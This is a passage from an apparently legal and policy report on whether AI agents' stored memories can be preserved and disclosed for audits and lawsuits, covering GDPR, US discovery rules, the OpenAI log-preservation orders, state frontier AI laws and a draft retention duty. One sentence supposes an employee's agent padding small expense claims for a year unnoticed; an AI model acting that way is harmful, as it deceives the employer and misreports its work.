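Under the GDPR's principle of storage limitation, controllers may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as their purposes require. They also must not collect more than those purposes need. Holders therefore may not keep everything, even though an auditor would like them to. A memory service that secretly kept every deleted memory in case someone investigated would be breaking the law, and its customer probably would be too.

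The purposes can include keeping evidence. After the owner complains about a fraudulent payment, the app company can justify keeping the relevant memories, prompts and logs while it deals with the claim. It would find it much harder to justify keeping the same records about every customer for ten years. Between those extremes, the company has to choose a period it can defend, which gives a cautious company a reason to choose a short one.

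The right to erasure creates a similar tension. If the cheated supplier were the one investigating, the owner could ask the app company to delete the rule about invoices before any auditor arrived. The company could refuse if it needed the rule for a legal claim or if the law required it to keep the rule. If it knew of no dispute, it would probably comply and have its memory service delete the rule.

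The AI Act does not override these limits, because Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR in force. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. For a high-risk system, that minimum still gives the company a legal reason to keep its logs. The maker of an ordinary bookkeeping assistant has no such duty and must rely on its own need for the records.

### Where the household exemption stops

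The GDPR, like the AI Act, has an exemption for private use. It does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activities, so someone who runs OpenClaw only for her family has no duty to answer access requests from relatives mentioned in its notes. The Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that a man whose home security camera also filmed the public street was not engaged in a purely personal activity. Running an agent that writes to strangers or publishes posts about them might fall outside the exemption for a similar reason.

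The household exemption covers the user but not her suppliers. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. A company that hosts a private person's memories, or hosts the model that reads them, therefore still has duties under the GDPR, and she can demand a copy of her data from it.

If she runs an open-weight model and OpenClaw on her own laptop, there may be no such company. The OpenClaw Foundation provides the means in an everyday sense, but the recital refers only to controllers and processors, and the Foundation is neither. The user would then be the only party an auditor could approach under the Act or GDPR, and she is exempt from both. National law could still allow access to her laptop in a criminal investigation or a lawsuit.

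### What the British regulator expects

The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, enforced by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). On 24 November 2026, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk and innovation set out its expectations in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026). Malcolm wrote that organizations developing, deploying or integrating consumer agents must build in privacy from the start and be able to show on an ongoing basis that they comply. "Integrating" would naturally include an app company that adds a memory service to its product.

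He acknowledged that agents raise new questions about how the law applies, for example because their permissions to access data can change as they work. The ICO has closed a call for evidence and plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. The November statement creates no new duty. However, Malcolm warned that the ICO would act against organizations that rushed products to market without considering privacy or building meaningful controls for users.

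The ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, also advise people to check how much an agent can do without asking them, and to learn how to switch off, edit or delete what it remembers. This is sensible advice for someone whose assistant has standing permission to pay invoices. But if, after a bad payment, she deletes what the assistant remembers, she may lose the rule that explains why it paid, so she should save a copy first.

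## An employee's personal agent and the preservation of evidence in United States courts

In the United States, deleting an assistant's stored memories after a bad payment may destroy evidence. During the discovery stage of a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The duty to keep those documents starts earlier, when a party should reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a court can penalize a party that loses them.

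Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers documents and data in a party's "possession, custody, or control". Rule 45 uses the same phrase for nonparties who receive a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence. Subject to Inquiry (2026), a legal blog, notes that Rule 34 has no stated exception for data that an AI system generated or processed. An assistant's memory is therefore evidence like any other if it is relevant to the dispute.

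### Three tests of control

Possession is simple when the records are on a party's own computer, but control is harder because the rules don't define it and federal courts disagree about records that somebody else holds. The Sedona Conference, a research institute of judges, lawyers and academics, sorts the decisions into three tests in its *Commentary on Rule 34 and Rule 45 “Possession, Custody, or Control”* (2024).

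| Test | When a party controls another's copy | Circuits where some courts have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right | It has a legal right to obtain the copy | Third, and Fifth to Eleventh |
| Legal right plus notification | It has that right; if it doesn't, it must still tell its opponent who has the evidence | First, Fourth, Sixth, Tenth |
| Practical ability | It could obtain the copy in practice, even without a legal right | Second, Fourth, Eighth, Tenth, Eleventh, District of Columbia |

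A circuit is a group of federal courts under one court of appeals. Some circuits appear more than once because their own courts disagree.

The answer can therefore depend on where someone sues. According to the law firm Sidley, a New York magistrate judge said in a 2022 patent case that the practical ability to get documents from a sister company can amount to control. In *Robinson v. Moskus* (2020), the Central District of Illinois required a legal right to obtain the documents.

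The Sedona Conference wants courts to abandon the practical-ability test, because some courts have used it to hold parties responsible for records they could not obtain. In *A “Practical Control” Decision Rejects the “Legal Right” Standard*, Berman (2026) welcomes a recent ruling that applied the practical-ability test. Both tests have weaknesses. A company can escape the legal-right test by never giving itself a right to its employees' records, while the practical-ability test can hold a company responsible when an employee refuses to cooperate.

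### The client lunch

Arnold & Porter's *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees’ AI Agents* (2026) applies these rules to an employee whose personal agent orders her lunch most workdays. One day, while she is in a client meeting, the agent orders lunch for her and the client, then drafts an email asking her employer to reimburse the cost.

If the email goes out from her work account, the employer has a copy. The employer doesn't have her instructions to the agent, the drafts, the agent's memory or the record of what she approved. Those are in her own account with the AI company.

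The missing records could decide a dispute. If the employer later accused her of claiming a private meal as a business expense, the email would show only that she made the claim. The approval record might show whether the agent told her the amount and the guests' names before she agreed. The memory might contain a line such as "lunches on meeting days are business expenses", which the agent had inferred from a remark about one client. Without that line, the employer could conclude that she had been dishonest when the agent had made a mistake.

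Arnold & Porter, a law firm that advises companies, also describes the risk to the employee. Her agent's morning briefing might list a client's deadline next to a child's doctor's appointment, so somebody would have to redact it entry by entry before handing it over. When work and personal email are in separate accounts, a search can exclude the personal one.

Whether an employer controls the agent's records may depend on the employer's staff handbook. Many handbooks give the company a right to business data on employees' personal devices and accounts. In a court that applies the legal-right test, such a clause could oblige the employer to preserve the lunch records and produce them for an opponent. In a court that applies the practical-ability test, the employer might have the same duty even without the clause, if it could get the employee to export the records.

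### Agents whose memory stays with the developer

With always-on agents, model developers again hold the user's memory. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) announced one such agent on 21 October as a research preview for some paying subscribers in the United States. Duet monitors the user's connected apps, sends a brief each morning and keeps working when the user is away. According to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), the agent runs on its own cloud computer, uses the memory already in the user's Claude account, and asks before it sends a message or makes a payment. Competing products include OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark.

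With Duet, one company supplies the model, runs the agent and stores the memory. Personalization is therefore moving towards model developers in this part of the market, while memory services and programs such as OpenClaw move it away from them. An auditor investigating the lunch would have fewer companies to approach.

The employee can still change the evidence. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the memory as a list of short files that the user can read, edit or delete. Claude also adds to the files as she chats, so if she expects a dispute, she would be wise to copy them and pause the memory at once. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a conversation from its back-end storage within 30 days after a consumer deletes it.

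An employer can obtain records more easily from an agent it pays for than from an employee's personal agent. Claude Tag, for example, works inside a company's Slack workspace, and Anthropic keeps a record of that work separately from the Slack messages. The company's contract probably gives it a right to that record. But the company would have to preserve both the record and the Slack messages, because each has its own deletion rules.

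### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

The best-known test of a developer's duty to preserve users' data comes from a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* and other news organizations against OpenAI. The plaintiffs wanted to examine how people used ChatGPT to produce text that the plaintiffs say infringes their copyrights, but OpenAI was deleting some of the conversations.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages evidence disputes in the case, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked instead whether it could set aside or anonymize the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not told her whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where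 a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require deletion.

The order applied only from that day, so it could not bring back anything OpenAI had already deleted. It covered output logs and did not mention saved memories. A similar order in the lunch case would preserve the conversation in which the employee told her agent about client meals, but not necessarily the memory file as it was on the day of the lunch.

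The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the order would make it disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and to businesses, schools and governments. Wang refused on 16 May, but left OpenAI free to ask again. At a hearing later that month, she said the data would not become public and the order was "not forever" (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, 2025).

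OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In its June objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI called the order unprecedented and said no evidence in the record justified it. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

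If that inference is right, the surviving logs give a biased picture. Let δ be the share of conversations that users delete, d the rate of infringement in those, and r the rate in the rest. The true rate is

(1 − δ)r + δd,

so the surviving logs understate it by δ(d − r). With invented figures of δ = 10%, d = 5% and r = 1%, the true rate is 1.4%, but the surviving logs show 1%. An auditor who examined only the memories that users had chosen to keep could underestimate a problem in the same way.

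The duty to preserve new logs lasted about four and a half months. The two sides negotiated an end to it as of 26 September 2025, and the court approved their agreement on 9 October (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*). OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving data from selected accounts. The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, to comply with privacy law.

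Maatman and colleagues conclude that a conflict with privacy law won't by itself excuse a company that deletes relevant data, and that companies should build ways to pause deletion for particular users or regions. This would have helped in the OpenAI lawsuit, where the company had to keep deleted conversations for months, although most of the people who had deleted them presumably had nothing to do with the case. If a developer could pause deletion for one employee's account, a court dealing with the lunch would have no reason to make it preserve anyone else's data.

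### A sample of 20 million conversations

The parties still disputed who could read the preserved logs. The news organizations asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed (Lee, 2026). OpenAI later proposed to search those 20 million itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

Wang rejected that proposal and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. OpenAI asked her to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported her reply that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting use of the data. In a December memorandum, OpenAI (2025) also objected to an order to give the same logs to a second group of plaintiffs. Stein affirmed Wang's rulings on 5 January 2026,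 finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

Such a sample is useful for studying a product but nearly useless for studying one person. If OpenAI had drawn it at random from 10 billion conversations (an illustrative total), any particular conversation would have a 1 in 500 chance of being included. Even if the employee's conversation about lunch were in the sample, nobody could easily tell that it was hers.

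The two sides are still fighting over the logs. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations and concealing for two years that it had tools to search their content. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaching the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. Whichever side is right, any auditor would also have to ask for records and search tools without knowing which ones the holder has.

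### Confidentiality after *Heppner*

A criminal case in New York has made it harder for an employee to argue that her conversations with an AI agent are confidential. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after he received a grand jury subpoena. The FBI seized about 31 of the resulting documents at his home under a search warrant.

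In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's conversations with Claude. Attorney-client privilege did not apply, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner had not used it at his lawyers' direction. The conversations were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. The protection for lawyers' preparatory work did not apply because Heppner had written the documents on his own initiative. He also lost any privilege over information from his lawyers that he had typed into Claude.

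Rakoff quoted the January ruling in the OpenAI case, which found that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclose to an AI company and the company keeps in the normal course of business. But he acknowledged that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

*The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor*, an article by Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded an AI company for courts, criticizes Rakoff's decision. As its title suggests, the article objects to treating the AI as a party to a conversation, and the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association discusses this criticism. Rakoff considered a similar argument, that typing into Claude is like typing into a word processor in the cloud, and answered that using such a program isn't inherently privileged either. This answer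 is the weakest part of his opinion, because many people write notes for their lawyers in online documents, and it isn't obvious that they share the notes with the company that stores them.

*Heppner* decided only whether privilege protected documents that the government already had. It did not give anyone a new right to demand records from Anthropic, and other courts may disagree with it. The decision also rested partly on consumer terms. An earlier article by Arnold & Porter (2026) found that business products with strong confidentiality terms fare better in such disputes. An employee's personal agent will usually be a consumer product. If it reads a message from her lawyer while sorting her inbox, she may have waived her privilege even though she typed nothing herself, but no court appears to have decided this.

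### If the memory were somewhere else

The duty to preserve the lunch records would be the same wherever they were, but different people would have to carry it out.

| Where the agent's memory is | Who could preserve it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her account with the model's developer | The employee, or the developer under a court order | She edits a file, or a deleted conversation passes the 30-day limit |
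| A memory service behind an app | The app company, which can instruct the service | The service never kept the conversation, or the app company withdraws its encryption key |
| Her own laptop | The employee | She changes or loses the only copy |

The Sedona Conference gives the example of a company that outsources its payroll and can demand the records back. The company has control of the records even though they are on another firm's computers. An app company with a contract that lets it export its users' memories from Mem0 or Zep is in much the same position, so it could not refuse to produce them on the grounds that its supplier holds them. But the app company has these duties only if it is a party to the lawsuit or receives a subpoena. It would not be a party to a dispute between the employee and her employer, and it might delete the memories on schedule before it heard of the case.

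The same is true of a model developer. A federal law, the Stored Communications Act, bars many online services from giving a customer's content to private litigants without the customer's consent. If the Act covers the agent's provider, it is better to get a court order requiring the employee to export the records herself.

If the employee owns the laptop, she possesses the files on it, and her own duty to preserve them does not depend on any of the three tests. An examiner could copy the disk and recover much of what a self-hosted agent had done, provided she had switched off its automatic clean-up in time. Whether her employer controls those files is much less clear. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge, has examined the same problem with employees' phones and questions whether either of the main tests suits the way people now use them. If the employer owns the laptop, it probably possesses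 the files too.

### What an auditor gains from a lawsuit

Litigation can force a holder to do things that an auditor could not otherwise demand. Wang's order made OpenAI keep data that its users had told it to delete. Rule 34 also lets a party test or sample what its opponent produces. An auditor working as a party's expert could therefore ask to run the lunch request, or the bookkeeping assistant's invoices, with and without a suspect memory.

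Only the parties have this power, so an auditor with no role in the case can't use it. It also covers only the issues in dispute. Arnold & Porter (2025) advises companies that they can often object to producing prompts, outputs or logs that don't relate directly to a claim or defence, and that requests must be proportionate to the case. The employer could probably get the agent's memories about client meals, but not a general review of how the agent treats money.

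The evidence also has to survive until somebody expects a lawsuit. If an employee's agent pads small expense claims for a year, she and her employer may both miss it. Until one of them notices, discovery rules don't require either to keep the agent's memory, and nobody can use those rules to test it. Routine audits would need a duty to retain and disclose such records even when there is no dispute.

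## Could storage firms and framework makers be required to keep and disclose state?

Three American states now regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, and Illinois will require annual outside audits. None of these laws would require anyone to keep the bookkeeping assistant's rule about invoices, because they apply to companies that train very large models, and a company can store memories without training one.

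### Whom the state frontier laws cover

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", defined in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) as persons who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two figures, and both take effect on 1 January 2027.

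Mem0 or Zep would qualify only if it trained such a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's definition leaves out companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other developers' models. That excludes the memory service, the bookkeeping app company and any company that rents a server to an OpenClaw user. The definition also excludes the OpenClaw Foundation, because a framework is not a model.

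A firm probably does not become a frontier developer by briefly fine-tuning a large open-weight model. All three laws add the computing for the original training run to any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read alone, those words could count the original developer's computing toward the firm's total. But the California and New York definitions also refer to the computing the person "has used, or intends to use", which more naturally means the person's own. On that reading only the tuning counts, and the example of tuning a 70-billion-parameter model took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than one 20-millionth of the threshold. Illinois omits the words about the person's own use, so its definition is slightly less clear, though a court would probably reach the same result.

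The laws do apply to a large developer that also stores its users' memories, as Anthropic does for Claude Duet, but its duties concern models. It must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model and keep anything it redacts from that report for five years. A user's notes don't modify the model, so they don't trigger a new report.

These laws also address harms much larger than a bad payment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls their three definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical. The definitions require a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That damage threshold is more than 800 times the $1.2 million payment run that Liang and colleagues simulated. The definitions also exclude harm from a model combined with other software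 if the model "did not materially contribute". If a memory service's overbroad note led to a disaster, the model's developer could try to invoke this exclusion by blaming the note.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary to check that it complies with the law's requirements on safety frameworks and reports. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor might learn how the developer tests models with memories, if its framework covers such tests, but would have no reason to open an individual firm's memory store.

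These laws won't come to cover memory services on their own. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, but these would come from the same kind of company. California will review its definitions every year, but the review must keep them aimed at the frontier, and the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

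A new state law on AI memories might find support. The Illinois House voted 110 to 0 for a bill requiring audits, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A new law would also risk a federal challenge, because a presidential order directs agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### Brokers' records on other companies' computers

American securities law already covers required records that a third party stores. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep some records for at least six years and others for at least three. FINRA, the industry body that supervises most broker-dealers, reproduces the rule in *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025).

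If an outside firm prepares or stores these records, it must file a signed undertaking with the SEC. In it, the firm acknowledges that the records belong to the broker and promises to surrender them on request and to let the SEC examine them during business hours. An SEC examiner can therefore go directly to the outside firm. The broker remains responsible for the records regardless of its contract with that firm.

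Since 2023, a company that only owns the servers can give a lighter undertaking, in which it promises to facilitate access to a broker's records "within its ability" and not to impede it. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), this option is available only if the broker can reach its records without the company's help, including help decrypting them. During the rulemaking, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sent the SEC its own draft of such a letter, which suggests that a large storage company can accept a duty of this kind on terms it has helped to write.

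By analogy, a hosted service such as Mem0 would probably give the full undertaking, because it both writes and stores the memories. A company that rents out a server to run Mem0's open-source software could give the lighter one.

The rule also requires a broker to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, its date and time, who made it where applicable, and enough information to recreate the original. With such a trail, an auditor could recover the bookkeeping assistant's memory store as it was on 12 May.

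Some of the rule's details fit AI memory well. Brokers must keep powers of attorney and "other evidence of the granting of any discretionary authority" over an account, and a remembered instruction such as "do not ask before paying invoices" is close to a grant of discretion. If a change of computer system prevents a broker from reproducing certain reports in their original form, the broker must keep a record of what changed. A memory service that replaces its extraction method has the same problem. A broker that leaves the business must still keep its records for the rest of the required period.

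Some storage contracts let a provider delete a broker's records, typically because the broker has not paid its bill. In 2018, SEC staff took the view that such terms conflict with the rule and that a provider which deletes records this way may share liability, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-31*. A struggling app company might well stop paying its memory service, so a duty to keep memories would also need to address deletion for nonpayment.

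The rule works largely because brokers have to register. The SEC knows who they are, and a broker can't lawfully give its records to a storage firm that refuses to sign. The maker of a bookkeeping app doesn't register with any regulator, so lawmakers would have to define which assistants are covered before they could copy the rest of the rule. The rule also gives access to regulators, not to private auditors or cheated suppliers.

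### Europe's annulled telecoms directive

In 2006, the European Union adopted a directive that made telecoms companies keep records, for between six months and two years, of who had contacted whom, when and from where, so that the authorities could investigate serious crime. The directive didn't cover what people said or wrote.

The Court of Justice struck down the EU's Data Retention Directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The Court accepted the directive's aim but found its intrusion on privacy disproportionate. The directive covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to crime. It let officials look at the data without prior approval from a court or independent body, and it set retention periods without regard to how useful each kind of data was. It also did too little to prevent abuse and didn't require companies to keep the data within the EU.

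A duty to keep every assistant's memories would invite the same objections. The Court was concerned that phone records, taken together, allow precise conclusions about people's private lives. Memories are more revealing than phone records because they already contain such conclusions, written out in sentences generated by a language model.

Later rulings leave some room. *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) extended the Court's reasoning to national laws. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) then set out what a state may still require:

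- general retention of traffic and location data for a limited time, during a genuine and serious threat to national security;
- retention aimed at particular groups of people or places, to fight serious crime;
- general retention of the internet addresses from which people connect, for a limited time;
- a "quick freeze", in which an authority orders a company to preserve specified data that it already has.

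A short retention period doesn't make a general duty to retain data lawful. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court rejected a German law that required most of the data to be kept for ten weeks and location data for four. But in a second *La Quadrature du Net* case (2024), it allowed general retention of internet addresses, even for minor offences, provided that they were kept strictly separate from other data so that no one could use them to build a profile.

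These cases concern data kept for police and security services. The Court might be more lenient toward a retention duty meant to help users investigate a faulty product, particularly if users controlled access, but it hasn't decided such a case. European law requires banks to keep customer records for five years after the relationship ends, to combat money laundering. A duty would therefore have better prospects if it were limited to assistants that can do particular things, such as spend money, and required independent approval for any access without the user's consent.

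### The recorder in a car

An event data recorder stores a car's speed, braking and similar readings for a few seconds around a crash. It stores no sound or pictures. US federal rules don't require passenger cars to have one, but they regulate the recorders in cars that do.

Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. Anyone else needs one of five grounds to retrieve them: authorization from a court or an administrative authority, the owner's consent, a federal safety investigation, an emergency medical response, or traffic safety research. Safety investigators and researchers generally may not disclose who the owner is.

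The same arrangement would suit OpenClaw. The notes would stay on the owner's laptop under her control, and a cheated supplier would need a court's authorization to see the notes about invoices. No company would hold a copy that could be stolen.

Two technical rules are also worth copying. After an airbag has deployed in a frontal crash, the recorder must lock its data so that later events can't overwrite them. The manufacturer must also ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available. A framework could lock a copy of the notes and context whenever the agent pays an unfamiliar account, and its makers could publish a program for reading the copy.

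An important difference is that few drivers could alter a crash recorder, while the owner of a laptop can rewrite MEMORY.md in seconds and could probably rewrite the locked copy with a little more effort.

### A draft duty

Researchers have proposed similar records before. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. For agents that people run themselves, it suggests that suppliers of computing power or online tools could make access conditional on such measures. An activity log would show that the bookkeeping assistant paid an invoice, but an auditor would also need the assistant's memory to explain why.

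In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Zexun Wang (2026) would leave decisions about releasing dangerous models to their developers but give final authority over an agent's important actions to the organization that authorizes them and bears the consequences. A developer knows its model but not the contract, the other party or the approvals behind a payment. Wang also calls for keeping a record of each action, the policy that applied and any review.

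This is a good reason to place a retention duty on businesses that deploy agents. But Wang's paper compares policy documents, and the recording system it favours comes from Wang's own earlier work. The idea of a party that bears the consequences also fits poorly when the victim is an outside supplier. The business then has a motive to lose the record, so the duty has to extend to its storage firm.

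A law that combined these precedents might provide as follows.

1. *Who must comply.* Any business that offers an assistant able to spend money, make commitments or send personal data to outsiders, or that runs one for its own work. Private users have no duty.

2. *What it keeps.* A dated copy of the memory store for each day, with the text of every change in between; a retrieval log of what memory text entered the context before each such action; and the versions of the model, framework, extraction method and instructions in use.

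3. *For how long.* 180 days. The record of how a memory arose lasts until 180 days after the memory itself has gone.

4. *Who may see it.* The user, at any time. An auditor may see it with the user's consent or with the approval of a court or independent authority, and an injured person may apply for that approval.

5. *Outside storage.* A firm that stores the records signs an undertaking to preserve them and hand them over. The business remains responsible.

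The second sentence of point 3 covers old rules, because a flat 180-day limit, like the AI Act's six-month minimum, would let the business delete the record of the invoice rule's creation while the rule was still in force. Other laws already count the retention period from the end of use. Illinois, for example, requires a developer to keep its audit report for as long as a model is deployed and for five years afterward.

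The daily copy isn't enough without a record of the changes made between copies. If the owner added a rule at nine, the assistant acted on it at ten and the owner deleted it at eleven, a copy made at midnight would miss it. When a service such as Cloudflare's writes an answer instead of returning stored lines, the retrieval log has to contain the text of that answer.

| Where the state is | What the draft would secure | What could still go wrong |
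|---|---|---|
| A memory service behind an app | The store for any day, from the app company and the service | The app company could withdraw the key to the service's copy |
| An app company's own memory software | The store and the retrieval log | No second copy exists to check them against |
| A model developer that also runs the agent | All the records, in one place | One company has all the evidence about its own product |
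| OpenClaw on a firm's computer | The notes, transcripts and versions | The firm could alter the files before it copied them |
| OpenClaw on a private user's laptop | Nothing | She could delete everything |
| Memory that only the user's device can unlock | Encrypted daily copies | She could refuse to unlock them, or erase the keys |
| An adapter on a firm's machine | Each version of the file and the name of its base model | The file has no readable rule, so the auditor must test it |

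The draft would achieve the most for the hosted memory service, where two companies would have to keep matching records. The law should also require the app company to keep any encryption key working for the full period.

The draft has to accept copies of locked memory that the storage firm can't read. A court could still order the owner to unlock her copy for 12 May, and might penalize her if she erased the keys after learning of the dispute.

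### What the records would cost

Storage would be cheap. A store of 2,000 memories at 40 characters each, slightly longer than the invoice rule, takes up 80 KB. A complete copy every day for 180 days comes to

80 KB × 180 = 14.4 MB per user,

or 14.4 TB for a million users. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, that is $288 a month for all of them, or about a third of a cent per user per year. Keeping one full copy and then only the changes would cost far less. With 1 KB of changes a day, the total falls to about 259 KB per user.

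A careless rule could make this much more expensive by requiring daily copies of the lists of numbers that memory services use for searches. These lists take up far more space than the text. If each list has 1,536 numbers of four bytes, the lists for 2,000 memories take up about 12 MB. Daily copies would fill 2.2 GB per user over the period and cost about $44,000 a month for a million users. The copies would be almost entirely redundant, because a memory's list changes only when its text or the encoding program does, so the service could keep each list once instead.

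The retrieval log is also small if it refers to unchanged memories by number. If the assistant makes 50 searches a day, each search returns ten memories and each reference takes 40 bytes, the log grows by 20 KB a day and reaches 3.6 MB after 180 days. The draft requires entries only for consequential actions, so the real figure would be lower.

The larger drawback is the risk to privacy, though 180 copies don't expose 180 times as much as one, because they mostly repeat the same lines. A thief would gain the memories that the user had deleted. If she removed two a day, the archive would contain 360 that were no longer in her live store. These could easily be the ones she most wanted to erase, such as a diagnosis or a former partner's name. The dates would also show when her life changed. The 180 days should therefore be a maximum as well as a minimum.

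### Users and software beyond the law's reach

Some people who dislike the duty will move to self-hosted assistants. A business that does so would still be covered, because the draft applies to any business that runs an agent for its own work, but it could falsify its records without a storage firm noticing. Private users who move would escape the duty entirely. The draft exempts them because a duty to archive one's own notes for inspection would be oppressive and nearly impossible to enforce.

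Chan and colleagues' idea of conditional access could reach some of the businesses. For example, a bank might accept payments from a firm's agent only if the agent kept a suitable log. This would work even for an agent that ran entirely on the firm's own machine, because the money would still pass through the bank. But it would give banks considerable power over firms' choice of software, and a bank can't easily tell whether a log is complete.

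If a law required the maintainers of OpenClaw, which is free software, to build in a 180-day archive, anyone could still remove it from the code and publish the result. Some free software projects have no organization behind them, and volunteers would face penalties for records they never see. It makes more sense to put the requirement on the businesses that use the software and ask maintainers only for an archive function that businesses can turn on. OpenClaw already saves and exports detailed records, so this would be a modest addition.

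### Thieves, police and small firms

The most serious objection seems to be that an archive of memories would attract criminals, and that the police would soon ask for it too. A law could limit official access, but a later government could change the law after companies had built the archive.

Splitting control of the archive would reduce the danger. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national scheme for identifying the people behind agents, which is due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security holds people's verified identities, and the State Information Center holds the links between agents and pseudonyms. Neither has the other's records, so an investigator has to compel both bodies to learn who is behind an agent.

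A memory archive could work similarly. At the end of each day, the memory service would encrypt that day's copy with an independent custodian's public key. A public key can encrypt data but not decrypt it, so the service could add to the archive without being able to read it. To open the copy for 12 May, an auditor would need the file from the service and the custodian's private key. If each organization independently had a 2% chance of a serious break-in during a year, the chance of both being broken into that year would be 0.04%, but the live store would remain as exposed as it is today.

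He and his colleagues admit that their separation is institutional, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. Their best argument is that compelling both agencies would at least leave a record in two places. The paper predates the scheme's launch, and some of its authors work for bodies that help run the scheme. A custodian in another country would offer more protection, though it might also delay a legitimate audit.

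Storage costs alone understate the burden on small firms, because staff must also answer requests for records. For an app with 10,000 users, the daily copies would cost about $3 a month. If one user in a thousand asked for records each year and each request took three hours of staff time at $60 an hour, the requests would cost $1,800 a year, about 50 times as much as the storage, excluding legal fees.

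An exemption for small firms would remove this cost, but it would also leave out many of the bookkeeping assistants the duty is meant to cover. Exempting small actions, such as payments under a set amount, would be better. Memory services could also do the work once for all their customers. Zep already offers retention schedules and legal holds, so an app company might only need to choose the right settings. Firms that host their own software would have to do the work themselves.

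### Narrower duties

**Preservation on notice** would require firms to keep records only after someone asks, which would avoid a general archive. The Stored Communications Act already requires online services to preserve existing records for 90 days when a government body asks, and the government can renew the request once for another 90 days. Lawmakers could let users and injured people send similar notices to anyone who holds an assistant's memory. This would be much easier to defend in Europe than a general archive, since it resembles the "quick freeze" that the Court of Justice allows.

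But notice can't recover data that has already been deleted. Suppose a firm checks its accounts every 90 days and fraudulent payments are spread evenly over that time. If the model's developer deletes prompts after 30 days, a notice sent as soon as the check finds the fraud would save the relevant prompt in only a third of cases. Notice would work better with a service that keeps a history of each memory, as Mem0 does.

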